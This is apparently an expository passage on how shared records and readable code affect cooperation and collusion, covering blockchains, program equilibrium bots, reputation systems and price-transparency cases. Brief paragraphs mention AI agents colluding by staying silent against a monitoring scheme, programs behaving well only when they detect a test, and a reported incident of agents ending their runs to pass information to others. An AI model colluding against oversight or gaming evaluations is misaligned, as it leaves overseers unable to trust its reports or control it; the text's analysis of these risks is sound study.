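Records that rivals can read may strengthen both competition and collusion. Cong and He (2019) argue this about blockchains, ledgers that many parties keep jointly without a central record-keeper, in *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts*. A blockchain can run smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms of a deal automatically, for example by releasing a payment once the ledger shows that the goods have arrived. Buyers who can't tell a reliable newcomer from a fraud can trust such a contract. Cong and He argue that smart contracts can therefore reduce the disadvantage of newcomers, bring more sellers into the market and leave consumers better off.

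The same ledger also informs the parties that maintain it, since they can't agree on a record without learning something about what happened. Cong and He conclude that this can make collusion easier, because the information helps firms tell a rival's cheating from weak demand. Firms in Green and Porter's model couldn't tell the two apart, which led to price wars.

A small example shows how the two effects compare. Two sellers offer an identical product and share the market at a high price, but neither can see the other's price or orders. No buyers turn up in one month out of five, and a seller without orders cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it, so ε = 0.2. Undercutting always leaves the rival without orders, so q = 1. With n sellers, the deal holds if δ is at least (1 − 1/n)/(1 − ε). For two sellers, that is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

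Suppose the two sellers record their prices and orders on a shared ledger. Each can then see every price cut, and neither mistakes a month without buyers for a price cut, so the δ required for collusion falls from 0.63 to 0.5. If the ledger showed only orders, a price cut in a month without buyers would go unnoticed, and the required δ would be about 0.56. If smart contracts also bring in a third seller, the required δ with prices on the ledger rises to 0.67, slightly above the original 0.63, so collusion becomes a little harder overall.

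The result depends on how hard the market was to read before the ledger. If no buyers turned up in 30 percent of months instead of 20, two sellers without a ledger would need a δ of 0.71 to collude, so the ledger would make collusion easier even with the third seller. The two effects cancel out at 25 percent. If the market was already easy to read, or if the ledger attracts no newcomers, only one of the effects is large.

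### Programs that read each other's code

Logs support cooperation through later rounds, so they can't help two agents that will never meet again, but readable code can. Tennenholtz introduced the underlying idea in 2004, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends it. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that takes the other's code as input and returns either cooperation or deviation. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program.

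Tennenholtz's CliqueBot, the simplest example, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and deviates otherwise. With the same payoff table as before, two players who both submit CliqueBot cooperate and get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 0, because CliqueBot deviates. This doesn't require a second round, because CliqueBot responds to a changed program in the same round. Mutual deviation also remains an equilibrium.

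CliqueBot is fragile because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It would defect against a program that does the same thing but has one extra space in its code, so two cooperative programs from different developers would defect against each other. Later researchers therefore designed programs that examine what the other program does. Some simulate the other program, but two programs that simulate each other can get stuck in an endless loop. Others search for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate.

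DupocBot, which Critch and colleagues described in 2022, is short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and deviates otherwise. As long as the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, nobody can exploit DupocBot, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. Against a program that always deviates, no such proof exists, so DupocBot deviates too.

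Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the permitted proof length is large enough. This may be surprising, because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. The result follows from Löb's theorem in logic. Here P stands for the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy."

1. If a short enough proof of P existed, each copy would find it and cooperate, so P would be true.
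2. The proof system can establish this itself. It can prove that if P has a short enough proof, then P is true.
3. Löb's theorem holds that a system able to prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. Critch and colleagues used a version for proofs of limited length.
4. So a proof of P exists, both copies find it, and both cooperate.

The default action affects the outcome. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will deviate. Two copies of CupodBot deviate against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than DupocBot, because the four steps above work equally well with deviation in place of cooperation.

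Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. In their proof system, swapping the labels of the two actions turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement. The two programs' searches for a proof therefore succeed or fail together, so the programs take opposite actions. Since DupocBot cannot be exploited, it defects and CupodBot cooperates, for payoffs of 3 and −1 respectively.

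These programs are idealised, because a complete search through all proofs of a given length would end eventually but take far too long in practice. Duclaux and colleagues proved theorems about the outcomes instead of running the searches. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of formal proof, and Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, checked them.

Program equilibrium also assumes that the code on display is the code that runs. A player could show CliqueBot but run a program that always deviates, earning 3 against a CliqueBot that reads the displayed code. Suppose the other side can detect a swap before play with probability p. Swapping then earns 3(1 − p) on average, compared with 2 for honest play, so a check that catches at least one swap in three is enough to deter it.

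### When code is only partly visible

Agents will rarely be able to read each other's complete code. One agent may be able to test another by sending it questions, or may know only which company built it. In Duclaux and colleagues' model of this partial transparency, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief lists the programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. A transparency map assigns a belief to each possible opponent. The program learns nothing about which opponent it faces if the map assigns them all the same belief, and the code is fully visible if each opponent's belief gives that opponent probability 1.

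Their main theorem concerns undetectable deviations. A player has them if, for any program it might submit and any belief that program might receive, the player could submit another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes whatever action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria in which players do not randomise between programs can produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the ordinary one-round game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection.

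In any equilibrium, each player's action must be a best response to the other's, as in the ordinary game. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium but A's action is not a best response to B's. A could then switch to a program that looks the same but plays the best response. B's program would receive the same belief and act as before, so A would be better off, which means the original pair was not an equilibrium.

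Duclaux and colleagues also prove the step for a single player, which is enough to rule out cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If only A has undetectable deviations, A must deviate in any such equilibrium. B would then get −1 by cooperating but could secure at least 0 by submitting a program that deviates, so B deviates as well.

The shop that hands out discount codes in an unlogged chat has the same kind of freedom. For a log, the equivalent condition is q = ε, meaning that a breach doesn't change the other side's evidence. A partly informative log can still sustain a bargain if the agents are patient, but when there is only one round, no later rounds can make up for weak evidence.

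If agent A examines agent B's program only by sending it test requests, B can submit a program that behaves well on those requests and however B likes on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the program can't tell real requests from tests. They relate this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when they are being evaluated.

### An experiment with eight programs

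Duclaux and colleagues studied how much visibility cooperation needs between these extremes, using a library of eight programs and the payoffs 2, 3, −1 and 0 from the first table. The library includes DupocBot, CupodBot, a program that always deviates and one that always cooperates. TitForTatBot simulates how the opponent would treat the unconditional cooperator and copies that action. The other three choose by running similar simulations, such as how the opponent would treat a program that always deviates.

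Some methods of supervising AI systems rely on one agent to report another's faults. If both agents stay silent, they cooperate at the expense of the people who depend on the check. Duclaux and colleagues regard this as collusion and a safety problem. They also point to reports on the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

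With fully visible code, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate. The second is a single equilibrium in which each player chooses at random among three programs. Both cooperate with a probability of 11/18, and they earn 1.5 each on average. In the third, both always deviate. DupocBot is the only program that appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and both players choose it at least one time in nine.

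An equilibrium may exist without anyone reaching it, so Duclaux and colleagues also simulated which programs would spread in a large population. Programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. All 1,000 simulated populations, which started from random mixtures of the eight programs, ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside TitForTatBot and the unconditional cooperator.

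They then added two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one named target. In that larger library, 97.5 percent of populations reached full cooperation. The troll that targets DupocBot slowed DupocBot's recovery when it became rare, because the troll cooperated with programs that always deviate but not with DupocBot.

For the main experiment, Duclaux and colleagues blurred the code by giving each program a belief about its opponent, with the highest probabilities on programs resembling the real one. They measured resemblance by how often two programs act differently against the eight opponents and, separately, by how much their code differs. The transparency level, t, is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes on average. It runs from 0, when the belief provides no information, to 1, when it identifies the opponent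 exactly.

Each program also had a caution level, α. A program cooperated if its belief gave a probability of at least α to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. At α = 0.8, for example, DupocBot's blurred version cooperates if its belief gives at least an 80 percent chance that the opponent is a program it can prove will cooperate. This version can be exploited, because the real opponent may be a program that it can't prove will cooperate.

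For each level of caution, the table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Belief based on behaviour | Belief based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With beliefs based on behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, both players deviated in every equilibrium at a transparency level of t = 0.47. At t = 0.48 and every higher level, there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

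Cooperation needed little information when programs were not very cautious. Telling eight equally likely programs apart takes 3 bits. At t = 0.14, a reader has about 2.6 bits of uncertainty left, roughly as much as if it were choosing between six equally likely programs, but programs still cooperated fully at α = 0.5. At α = 1, a program cooperates only if it is certain, so any blur ended cooperation.

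Of the two ways of blurring, the one based on similar code was more useful at low caution, and the one based on similar behaviour was more useful at high caution. Two beliefs with the same transparency level remove the same share of uncertainty on average, but they may distinguish different pairs of programs. Cooperation depends on whether they distinguish partners from exploiters.

The experiment tested only eight programs, chosen by Duclaux and colleagues, under one set of payoffs. Mutual deviation also remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency. The finding that cooperation wins depends on large populations in which successful programs spread, which may not describe two firms that each pick an agent once very well. Duclaux and colleagues expect the pattern to carry over to advanced language models but have not tested this, and they acknowledge a wide gap between their toy programs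 and large neural networks. Access to a neural network's internal numbers does not by itself make it possible to prove what the network will do.

More transparency did not always mean more cooperation, either. When beliefs were based on behaviour, some cooperation occurred in three narrow ranges of low transparency: t = 0.03 at a caution level of 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 at 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 at 0.9. Some partly cooperative equilibria existed in these ranges, but the populations never settled. They cycled among four programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, and cooperated mutually in about a fifth of encounters on average. At a caution level of 0.8, raising t from 0.15 to 0.2 reduced cooperation from about a fifth to zero, where it stayed until t reached 0.48.

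A second exception comes from an unsolved problem in logic. DupocBot's encounters with two of the simulating programs depend on whether it can prove, within its length limit, that one of its own searches of the same length will fail. Nobody knows whether it can, and the results above assume that it can't. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, and 95.9 percent of populations reached it when code was fully visible. But for the more cautious programs, fully cooperative equilibria also appeared in some ranges of low transparency and vanished between those ranges and high transparency, so there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues leave open the general question of whether more transparency can ever remove an equilibrium outcome. A clearer belief can expose a deviation that used to go unnoticed, but it also changes the input to every program,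 and a program that cooperated on the old input may deviate on the new one.

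## Public records and cooperation among changing partners

Two agents that deal only with each other need no public record, because each remembers what the other did and can punish it without help. Agents on an open marketplace often have a new partner each time. If agent A lets agent B's requests lapse, B may not meet A again for a long time, and A's next partner does not know about the lapsed requests. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms*, cite a five-month sample from eBay in which 89 percent of encounters between traders were one-off.

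The data-request payoffs show how much extra patience this takes. Suppose N agents meet in random pairs every round, and only the victim of a deviation reacts, by never again working for the agent that deviated. The deviator gains 1 now and loses 2 each time it meets the victim, which happens in one round out of N − 1 on average. Deviating does not pay if

2δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)) ≥ 1, that is, if δ ≥ (N − 1)/(N + 1).

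The threshold is 1/3 for two agents, 0.60 for four, 0.82 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred. If everyone could see the deviation and refused to work for the deviator, the deviator would lose 2 in every later round, and the threshold would be 1/3 in a group of any size.

Economists use the term "community enforcement" for punishment by people other than the victim. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the medieval Maghribi traders and their overseas agents as a historical example of a community upholding cooperation.

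### Contagion without records

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation without records, with each member knowing only its own experience. Every agent cooperates until it has deviated or met a deviator, and from then on it deviates against everyone. Deviation spreads from partner to partner until the whole group has stopped cooperating, and the fear of this outcome deters the first deviation.

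Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, work through the case of four players. With the data-request payoffs, suppose A deviates against B. In the next round, A meets B again with probability 1/3 and gets 0. With probability 2/3, A meets one of the two agents that still cooperate and gets 3, while B deviates against the other. After that, everyone deviates and A gets nothing more. If W is the value of A's future after its first deviation, then

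W = (1/3)δW + (2/3) × 3, which gives W = 6/(3 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δW, which requires a δ of at least about 0.54. This is below the 0.60 needed if only the victim reacts, because an infected B also infects A's other partners.

As with the grim trigger, the threat works only if an agent that has met a deviator wants to pass the deviation on. In this example it does at any δ, because cooperating would give up 1 immediately and only delay the collapse.

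Contagion is fragile, though, because it punishes everyone for one agent's act. If each of the four agents accidentally fails to do its work in 1 percent of rounds, cooperation starts to collapse after about 25 rounds on average. Heller and Mohlin (2017) show in *Observations on Cooperation* that contagion also breaks down if a small fraction of the population follows fixed habits instead of maximizing their payoff, which is likely in any large group. The larger the group, the longer defection takes to spread back to the agent that started it. If the population is large relative to its members' patience, personal experience alone cannot support cooperation.

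### Labels and the refusal that looks like cheating

Kandori's paper also covers communities in which each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes according to a fixed rule. Such a community can reach any outcome that benefits all its members if partners can see each other's labels and the rule for updating them suits that outcome. A public agent registry could make the labels visible.

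A suitable rule is hard to find if the record shows only what an agent did. Suppose agents A, B and C process each other's data requests. In each round, two are paired and the third is idle.

1. B meets C. B does its work and C lets B's requests lapse.
2. A meets C, reads C's log and refuses to work for it. C does no work for A either.
3. A meets B, and B reads A's log.

A's log now contains one deviation and nothing else, as C's did when A read it. If B treats A as A treated C, A loses the 2 it could have earned with B. If A foresees this and δ is above 1/2, it does better to work for C in round 2. It loses 1 in that round but keeps its log clean, so it ends up with −1 + 2δ instead of 0. C then goes unpunished. If B instead overlooks the entry in A's log, agents will also overlook entries like C's, and they can cheat without losing anything.

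A log that also shows what the partner did solves the problem here:

| Agent | Own actions only | Own action and partner's action |
|---|---|---|
| A | Deviated | Deviated, partner deviated |
| B | Cooperated | Cooperated, partner deviated |
| C | Deviated, deviated | Deviated, partner cooperated; deviated, partner deviated |

The community can now put an agent in bad standing only if that agent deviated while its partner cooperated. A keeps its good standing and C loses it.

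### Which records are enough

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove general versions of these two results. In their model, a very large population meets in random pairs, members come and go, and each sees only the current partner's record. They study what members can sustain when members stay for a long time and records contain few errors.

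With a record of both partners' actions, the members can always sustain cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Members in good standing cooperate with each other, but if either partner is in bad standing, both deviate. A member returns to good standing after a set number of mutual deviations. The number has to be high enough to deter cheating and low enough that most members are in good standing at any time. With the data-request payoffs and a δ of 0.9, one round is enough, since a payoff of 2 lost in the next round is worth 1.8 today and cheating gains only 1. Unlike the rule in the example above, the one in their proof puts both partners in bad standing whenever one cooperated and the other did not, so the victim suffers too.

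A record that shows only an agent's own past actions often fails to sustain cooperation. In the data-request table, deviating gains 1 whatever the partner does. A recorded deviation also lowers an agent's later payoffs by the same amount whether or not it was justified. The agent therefore cooperates with everyone, including cheats, if that loss is above 1, and deviates against everyone if it is below 1. In both cases the agent ignores its partner's record, so a bad record brings no loss and everyone deviates. This argument leaves out the case in which the loss is exactly 1 and agents are indifferent. Clark and colleagues exclude such equilibria because they consider only those in which each agent strictly prefers its own action.

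Records of agents' own actions can be enough to sustain cooperation if deviating gains more against a deviator than against a cooperator. For example, if an agent that works for a cheat gets −2 instead of −1, refusing a cheat avoids a loss of 2, while cheating a cooperator still gains 1. If a bad entry reduces an agent's later payoffs by between 1 and 2, agents cooperate with cooperators and refuse cheats.

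To state the exact condition, let mutual cooperation be worth 1 to each agent and mutual deviation 0. Let g be the gain from deviating against a cooperator and l the loss from cooperating with a deviator. Both are 0.5 in the data-request game. Clark and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition of equilibrium, which also rules out outcomes that two partners could jointly improve on. Under this definition, they show that own-action records can support cooperation if g < l and either g < 1 or l > g + g². Otherwise everyone deviates.

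When g is 1 or more, cooperation depends on some agents that cooperate even with cheats. These agents have so many deviations on record that one more would exclude them for good, so they prefer to accept the loss. As a result, agents drop out more slowly and the others meet fewer cheats.

Heller and Mohlin find a similar threshold with a different model, in which each agent sees a few randomly chosen past actions of its partner and a few agents follow fixed habits. If g is greater than l, agents gain most from deviating against partners who are likely to cooperate. They would then be more inclined to cooperate with an agent known to deviate than with one that has a clean record, so a bad reputation would be an advantage, and everyone deviates. If g is less than l, seeing two past actions is enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone cooperates with a partner whose sample shows no deviations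 and deviates if it shows two or more. If it shows exactly one, some agents deviate and others don't.

They also studied samples that include information about the other side of each past deal. In one case, a reader learns only that a deal ended in conflict, not who was to blame, as when two traders accuse each other. Cooperation is then possible if a cheat gains less than half of what the victim loses. Larger gains need stronger punishment, with future partners deviating more than half the time after seeing a conflict. But each conflict appears on two records, so one conflict would lead to more than one new conflict, and distrust would spread through the population. In the data-request game, a cheat gains 1 and the victim loses 3, so cooperation is possible.

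| What readers see of a partner's past deals | When cooperation is possible | With data-request payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's own actions | Only if g is less than l, with further conditions in Clark and colleagues | No |
| Whether there was a conflict | If the cheat gains less than half the victim's loss (Heller and Mohlin) | Yes |
| Both sides' actions, in a small sample | If the cheat gains less than half the victim's loss (Heller and Mohlin) | Yes |
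| Both sides' actions, in a full record | Always (Clark and colleagues) | Yes |
| The partner's actions towards cooperators only | Always (Heller and Mohlin) | Yes |

The last row means that hiding information can help. If nobody can see how an agent treated a cheat, the agent can refuse to work for cheats without damaging its reputation.

These results suggest a practical fix for agent logs, which could record declining a deal separately from breaking one. Clark and colleagues consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which either partner can also walk away, leaving both with less than they would get from cooperation. Nobody gains by walking away from a cooperator, so agents can walk away as a punishment without being suspected of cheating. A record of each agent's own actions is then enough to sustain cooperation. In the example with three agents, A's log would show "declined" and C's would show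 "accepted and did not deliver".

The order of moves matters too. Suppose C does its share before A has decided whether to work. Refusing would give A a record of deviating against a cooperator, so A will want to cooperate, and C escapes punishment by moving first. Clark and colleagues show that such early moves undo cooperation even if the record includes both partners' actions. Cooperation survives if the record also reflects the partner's standing at the time, as labels can. Early moves are a concern for software agents that respond at different speeds.

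A weakness of such labels is that whether A's refusal was justified depends on C's label, which depends on the label of whoever C dealt with before, and so on. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky argue in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records* that existing models based on social standing can break down when what people know about each other changes, while models that score people only on how they behaved don't give people robust incentives.

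### Strangers with and without visible histories

Camera and Casari tested how people use such records. They recruited 160 people at Purdue University and put them into groups of four, whose members played a Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs. Each player got 25 points if both cooperated and 10 if both deviated. If only one deviated, that player got 30 and the other got 5. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.95. Each player took part in five games and never shared a group with the same person twice.

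The groups differed in what the players could see. In theory, full cooperation was possible in every version, because the players' δ was 0.95. Full cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.44 if deviation spreads by contagion, and at least 0.25 if everyone sees every deviation and stops cooperating at once.

| What players saw | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation in the first round |
|---|---|---|
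| Only the actions in their own pair, without names | 59.5% | 73.5% |
| Every action in the group, without names | 58.6% | 70.5% |
| Only their own pair, but with an option to pay 5 points to take 10 from the partner | 74.2% | 84.5% |
| Every action in the group, with an ID number for each player | 81.5% | 87.0% |

Removing the ID numbers from the history lowered cooperation by 23 percentage points, to the level of groups with no history at all. The option to punish raised cooperation nearly as much as the numbered history did, but punishing was costly. Groups with that option achieved 65 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 82 percent for groups with numbered histories.

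After a deviation, players punished the person who had cheated them when they met again. They largely ignored the numbered histories of how their current partner had treated others, although theories of community enforcement assume that players use them. In a group of four, a player has a one in three chance of meeting the same person in the next round, so this limited punishment was enough to make cooperation worthwhile, which required a δ of at least 0.5. Camera and Casari did not test ID numbers without histories, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from recognising a partner alone. Recognising a partner would help much less in a larger group. When they ran the version without any history in groups of 14, cooperation fell to 23.6 percent.

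Bolton and colleagues studied a market in which traders could not rely on meeting again. They had 144 students at Penn State University trade for 30 rounds, alternating between the roles of buyer and seller. The buyer and seller each started a round with 35 cents. The buyer could pay 35 cents for an item worth 50, and the seller could then either ship it at a cost of 20 or ship nothing. Shipping left each with 50 cents, while not shipping left the seller with 70 and the buyer with nothing.

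Bolton and colleagues compared three markets. In the strangers market, a buyer never met the same seller twice and knew nothing about the seller's past. The feedback market used the same matching, but each buyer saw the seller's complete shipping history. In the partners market, the same two people traded throughout. Buyers bought in 37 percent of rounds in the strangers market, 56 percent in the feedback market and 83 percent in the partners market. The feedback market had 2.8 times as many completed trades as the strangers market, and the partners market had 1.8 times as many as the feedback market. There were only three sessions of each market, and the difference in buying between the strangers and feedback markets was statistically weak (p = 0.08), though the difference in completed trades was clearer.

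In standard theory, feedback should work as well as a fixed partner, because the buyer has the same information about the seller in both markets. In the experiment it worked less well. One reason Bolton and colleagues give is that a buyer who tries a seller without a history produces information that mostly benefits later buyers. In the feedback market, such a purchase returned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents the buyer could have kept, whereas buying from a seller who had shipped the last order returned 40 cents. In the partners market, the buyer could use the information in later purchases, and 93 percent of buyers trusted a new seller, compared with 77 percent in the feedback market.

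Buyers also judged sellers partly by their own experience with other sellers. When a seller had shipped the previous order, buyers in the feedback market bought about 67 percent of the time if their own last purchase had arrived, but only 58 percent of the time if it had not. So part of the reward for a seller's honesty, or the punishment for dishonesty, went to other sellers.

Real feedback is also less reliable than the automatic and truthful records in this experiment. Bolton and colleagues report that eBay traders left feedback only about half the time. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) found that traders who rate each other tend to repay good or bad ratings in kind, which distorts the record and reduces trust. In their laboratory experiments, changing how feedback passed through the system made feedback more accurate and trade more efficient. Software logs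 could avoid this problem by recording both sides' actions directly, if neither agent can edit the log.

Agents may also make more use of histories than students did, because software can read a long record with almost no effort. Whether they do depends on how their developers built or instructed them.

### The same record in the hands of sellers

A record that helps traders avoid a cheat can also help sellers punish a competitor for cutting its price. Suppose a hundred cleaning firms use agents to bid for contracts, and each contract goes to the cheaper of two randomly chosen bidders. Firms can bid 10 or 6 above cost, and each has an equal chance of winning a tie. If both bid high, each earns 5 on average. If only one bids low, it earns 6 and the other earns nothing. If both bid low, each earns 3 on average.

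Each firm earns 3 per contract under ordinary competition. Bidding high together adds 2 to that, undercutting adds 3, and being undercut takes away 3. The data-request table has the same payoffs, except that the last is −1. If only the victim of a low bid could react, the firms would need a δ of 0.98 to keep prices high, the same as the hundred data-request agents. If every firm can look up every other firm's past bids, they can all bid low against any firm that has undercut before. That firm's average profit then falls from 5 to 3 per contract, and the required δ is again 1/3.

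The sellers can sustain high bids with a less detailed record than the data-request agents need. Bidding low instead of high gains a firm 1 against a high bidder and 3 against a low bidder, so firms have a stronger reason to bid low against a known undercutter than against anyone else. A record of each firm's own bids is therefore enough. Clark and colleagues note that when two sellers choose between a high and a low price, the gain from choosing the low price is larger against a low-priced rival whenever undercutting is profitable.

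The size of the price cut matters. If the low bid is 8 instead of 6, undercutting gains 3 while bidding high together is worth only 1 more than competition, so g is 3 and l is 4. These values fail the condition of Clark and colleagues, so a list of each firm's own bids cannot keep prices high in their model, though a record of both bids for every contract still can. Heller and Mohlin's model is less reassuring for buyers, since patient sellers need to see only two of a rival's past bids to keep prices high, whatever the size of the cut.

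Names matter for sellers, as they did in the laboratory, because without them a firm can see that somebody undercut but cannot tell whom to bid low against. Camera and Casari's groups gained nothing from a history without ID numbers, which suggests that publishing bids anonymously would help sellers less in enforcing a high price. But if only a few firms bid for each kind of contract, they may be able to work out who made which bid.

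## Published prices seen by rivals and by buyers

Cleaning firms that can look up each other's bids know who undercut them. Sellers without this information face secret price cuts, which are discounts that one cartel member quietly offers to some customers. *A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) treats these as the main problem of any cartel. The other members may suspect a secret cut when they lose more of their old customers than chance would explain. Stigler concluded that collusion works best against buyers who report fully and truthfully what sellers offer them. A government does this when it opens sealed bids in public and names each bidder.

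Stigler had also written, in 1961, about buyers, who need time and effort to find out who charges what. A seller has little reason to cut a price if few buyers will notice. Publishing a price shows it to both rivals and buyers. Seller-side transparency is the extent to which rivals can see prices, and buyer-side transparency is the extent to which buyers can.

### Two sellers of identical goods

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply, and together they earn 1 per round if both charge the monopoly price, which here is the most that buyers will pay. A share b of buyers compares prices and buys from the cheaper seller. The rest choose without comparing prices, and half go to each seller.

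If both sellers hold the monopoly price, each earns 1/2. A seller who charges slightly less keeps its half of the buyers who don't compare prices and wins all of the share b who do, so its profit rises by b/2 to b + (1 − b)/2 = (1 + b)/2.

Under ordinary competition, each seller earns (1 − b)/2 on average. It can always get that much by charging the full price to the buyers who never look elsewhere, and undercutting competes away anything more. The sellers have to vary their prices unpredictably, because a rival would undercut any price it could foresee. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, use a model of this kind, which Varian proposed in 1980, and derive the same profit for any number of sellers. The sellers can sustain the monopoly price if

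δ ≥ ((1 + b)/2 − 1/2)/((1 + b)/2 − (1 − b)/2) = (b/2)/b = 1/2.

The share of buyers who compare prices does not affect how patient sellers must be to collude. When more buyers compare, a seller gains more by cheating but also loses more in the competition that follows, and the two increases always cancel out. Schultz (2005), in *Transparency on the Consumer Side and Tacit Collusion*, reached the same conclusion for identical goods. Two patient sellers could therefore hold the monopoly price even if software agents compared prices for every customer.

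Buyers' information matters if the sellers fail to collude. The average buyer then pays 1 − b times the monopoly price, so buyers who compare prices also lower them for those who don't.

Collusion is easier to sustain when rivals notice price cuts sooner. Suppose a seller notices its rival's price cut only after T rounds, because it blames weak demand for the lost customers. The cheat then gains b/2 in each of those rounds and loses b/2 in every later one, so collusion requires δ^T ≥ 1/2. The minimum δ is 0.5 if sellers notice after one round and about 0.92 if they notice after eight. The table shows the average price that buyers pay, as a share of the monopoly price, for two sellers with a δ of 0.9 who collude whenever they can.

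| Buyers who compare prices | Sellers notice a cut after eight rounds | Sellers notice a cut after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1 |

A website that publishes every price might double the share of buyers who compare prices and let sellers notice each other's cuts at once. In this example, the price would rise from 0.70 to 1. If the sellers could already see each other's prices but had never managed to coordinate, the website would lower the price from 0.70 to 0.40. If they were already colluding, it would not change the price.

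### Goods that differ

Schultz found that collusion is harder when buyers know more about prices, if the goods differ. In his model, two sellers stand at opposite ends of a street and buyers live along it. Walking the whole street costs a buyer t, so buyers who know both prices still prefer the nearer shop unless the other is cheaper by more than the extra walk costs. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco 2018) builds on this model, and its formulas show the effect when the sellers are otherwise alike.

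Under ordinary competition, each seller charges t/b and earns t/(2b). If they agree on a higher price p, each earns p/2. A cheat then chooses the most profitable lower price, which brings in (t + bp)²/(8bt). Putting these three profits into the usual fraction gives

δ ≥ (bp − t)/(bp + 3t).

The formula holds as long as p is at most 2t above the competitive price, because when p is higher, a cheating seller would win every buyer who compares prices.

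Suppose t is 1 and the agreed price is 3. If half the buyers know both prices, a seller gains about 0.06 by cheating and loses 0.5 in each later round of competition, so the sellers need a δ of at least 0.11 to sustain the agreed price. If all buyers know both prices, the gain from cheating is 0.5 and the loss in each later round is 1. The gain grows eightfold while the loss only doubles, so the required δ rises to 0.33. The competitive price falls from 2 to 1.

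Informing more buyers about prices weakens collusion less as the sellers' goods become more alike, until the share of informed buyers no longer matters. Buyer-side transparency should therefore do most to break up collusion among sellers whose locations or products differ, such as petrol stations. Luco adds a delay before rivals notice a price cut and finds that a shorter delay raises the price the sellers can sustain. Whether published prices help buyers then depends on how much sooner rivals see a price cut and how many more customers see it.

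### Danish concrete

In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for two grades of ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to strengthen competition. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for these grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year.

Until then, sellers had given customers confidential discounts from their list prices, the secret cuts that Stigler described. The published figures came from actual invoices, so every rival could see the discounts. Montag reports that Denmark repealed the rule shortly afterwards.

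Albæk and his co-authors had no comparison market in which the authority kept prices secret. They looked for other causes and concluded that neither an upturn in business nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the price increase. Their case therefore rests on the size and timing of the increase and the lack of a good alternative explanation.

### Chilean petrol

Chile offers a better test because the government introduced the same rule in different places at different times. From March 2012, petrol stations around the capital, Santiago, had to post their prices on a public website and update them within 15 minutes of any change. Other regions joined in stages until the website covered the whole country in July. Luco compared stations in regions that had joined with stations in regions that had not, so events that affected all of Chile at once could not distort the result.

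Luco used prices that a consumer agency had collected at stations in six large cities from 2010 to 2013, before and after the website opened. Margins, measured as the pump price minus taxes and the wholesale price, rose by about 6.5 pesos per litre, or 9 percent, after the opening. They rose by almost as much when he excluded data after August 2012, and by between 8 and 11 percent when he left out any one of the six cities. The four largest brands raised their margins by similar amounts, and neither a later merger nor shared ownership of stations accounted for the increase.

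The staggered start has limits, though. The group of stations still waiting to join shrank every month and was empty by July, and the cities in the data had only four starting dates. Luco used statistical methods suited to so few groups and also repeated the analysis with randomly assigned starting dates. He judged that chance was an unlikely explanation for his results.

The change in margins varied widely between neighbourhoods, from a rise of around 12 percent in the poorest areas to a fall of 4 percent in the richest. To find out why, Luco used records from a smartphone app that showed where people were when they looked up petrol prices. Where few people searched, margins rose with the number of searches, but they fell where searching was common. Once he took searching into account, income no longer had a statistically significant effect.

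This fits a market in which stations learned to use the website faster than drivers did. But Luco could not control how much people searched, and drivers may search more where prices already differ or are about to fall. The app data also did not distinguish drivers from station managers checking on rivals. Some of the searches in areas with rising margins may therefore have come from station managers, which would also fit the theory.

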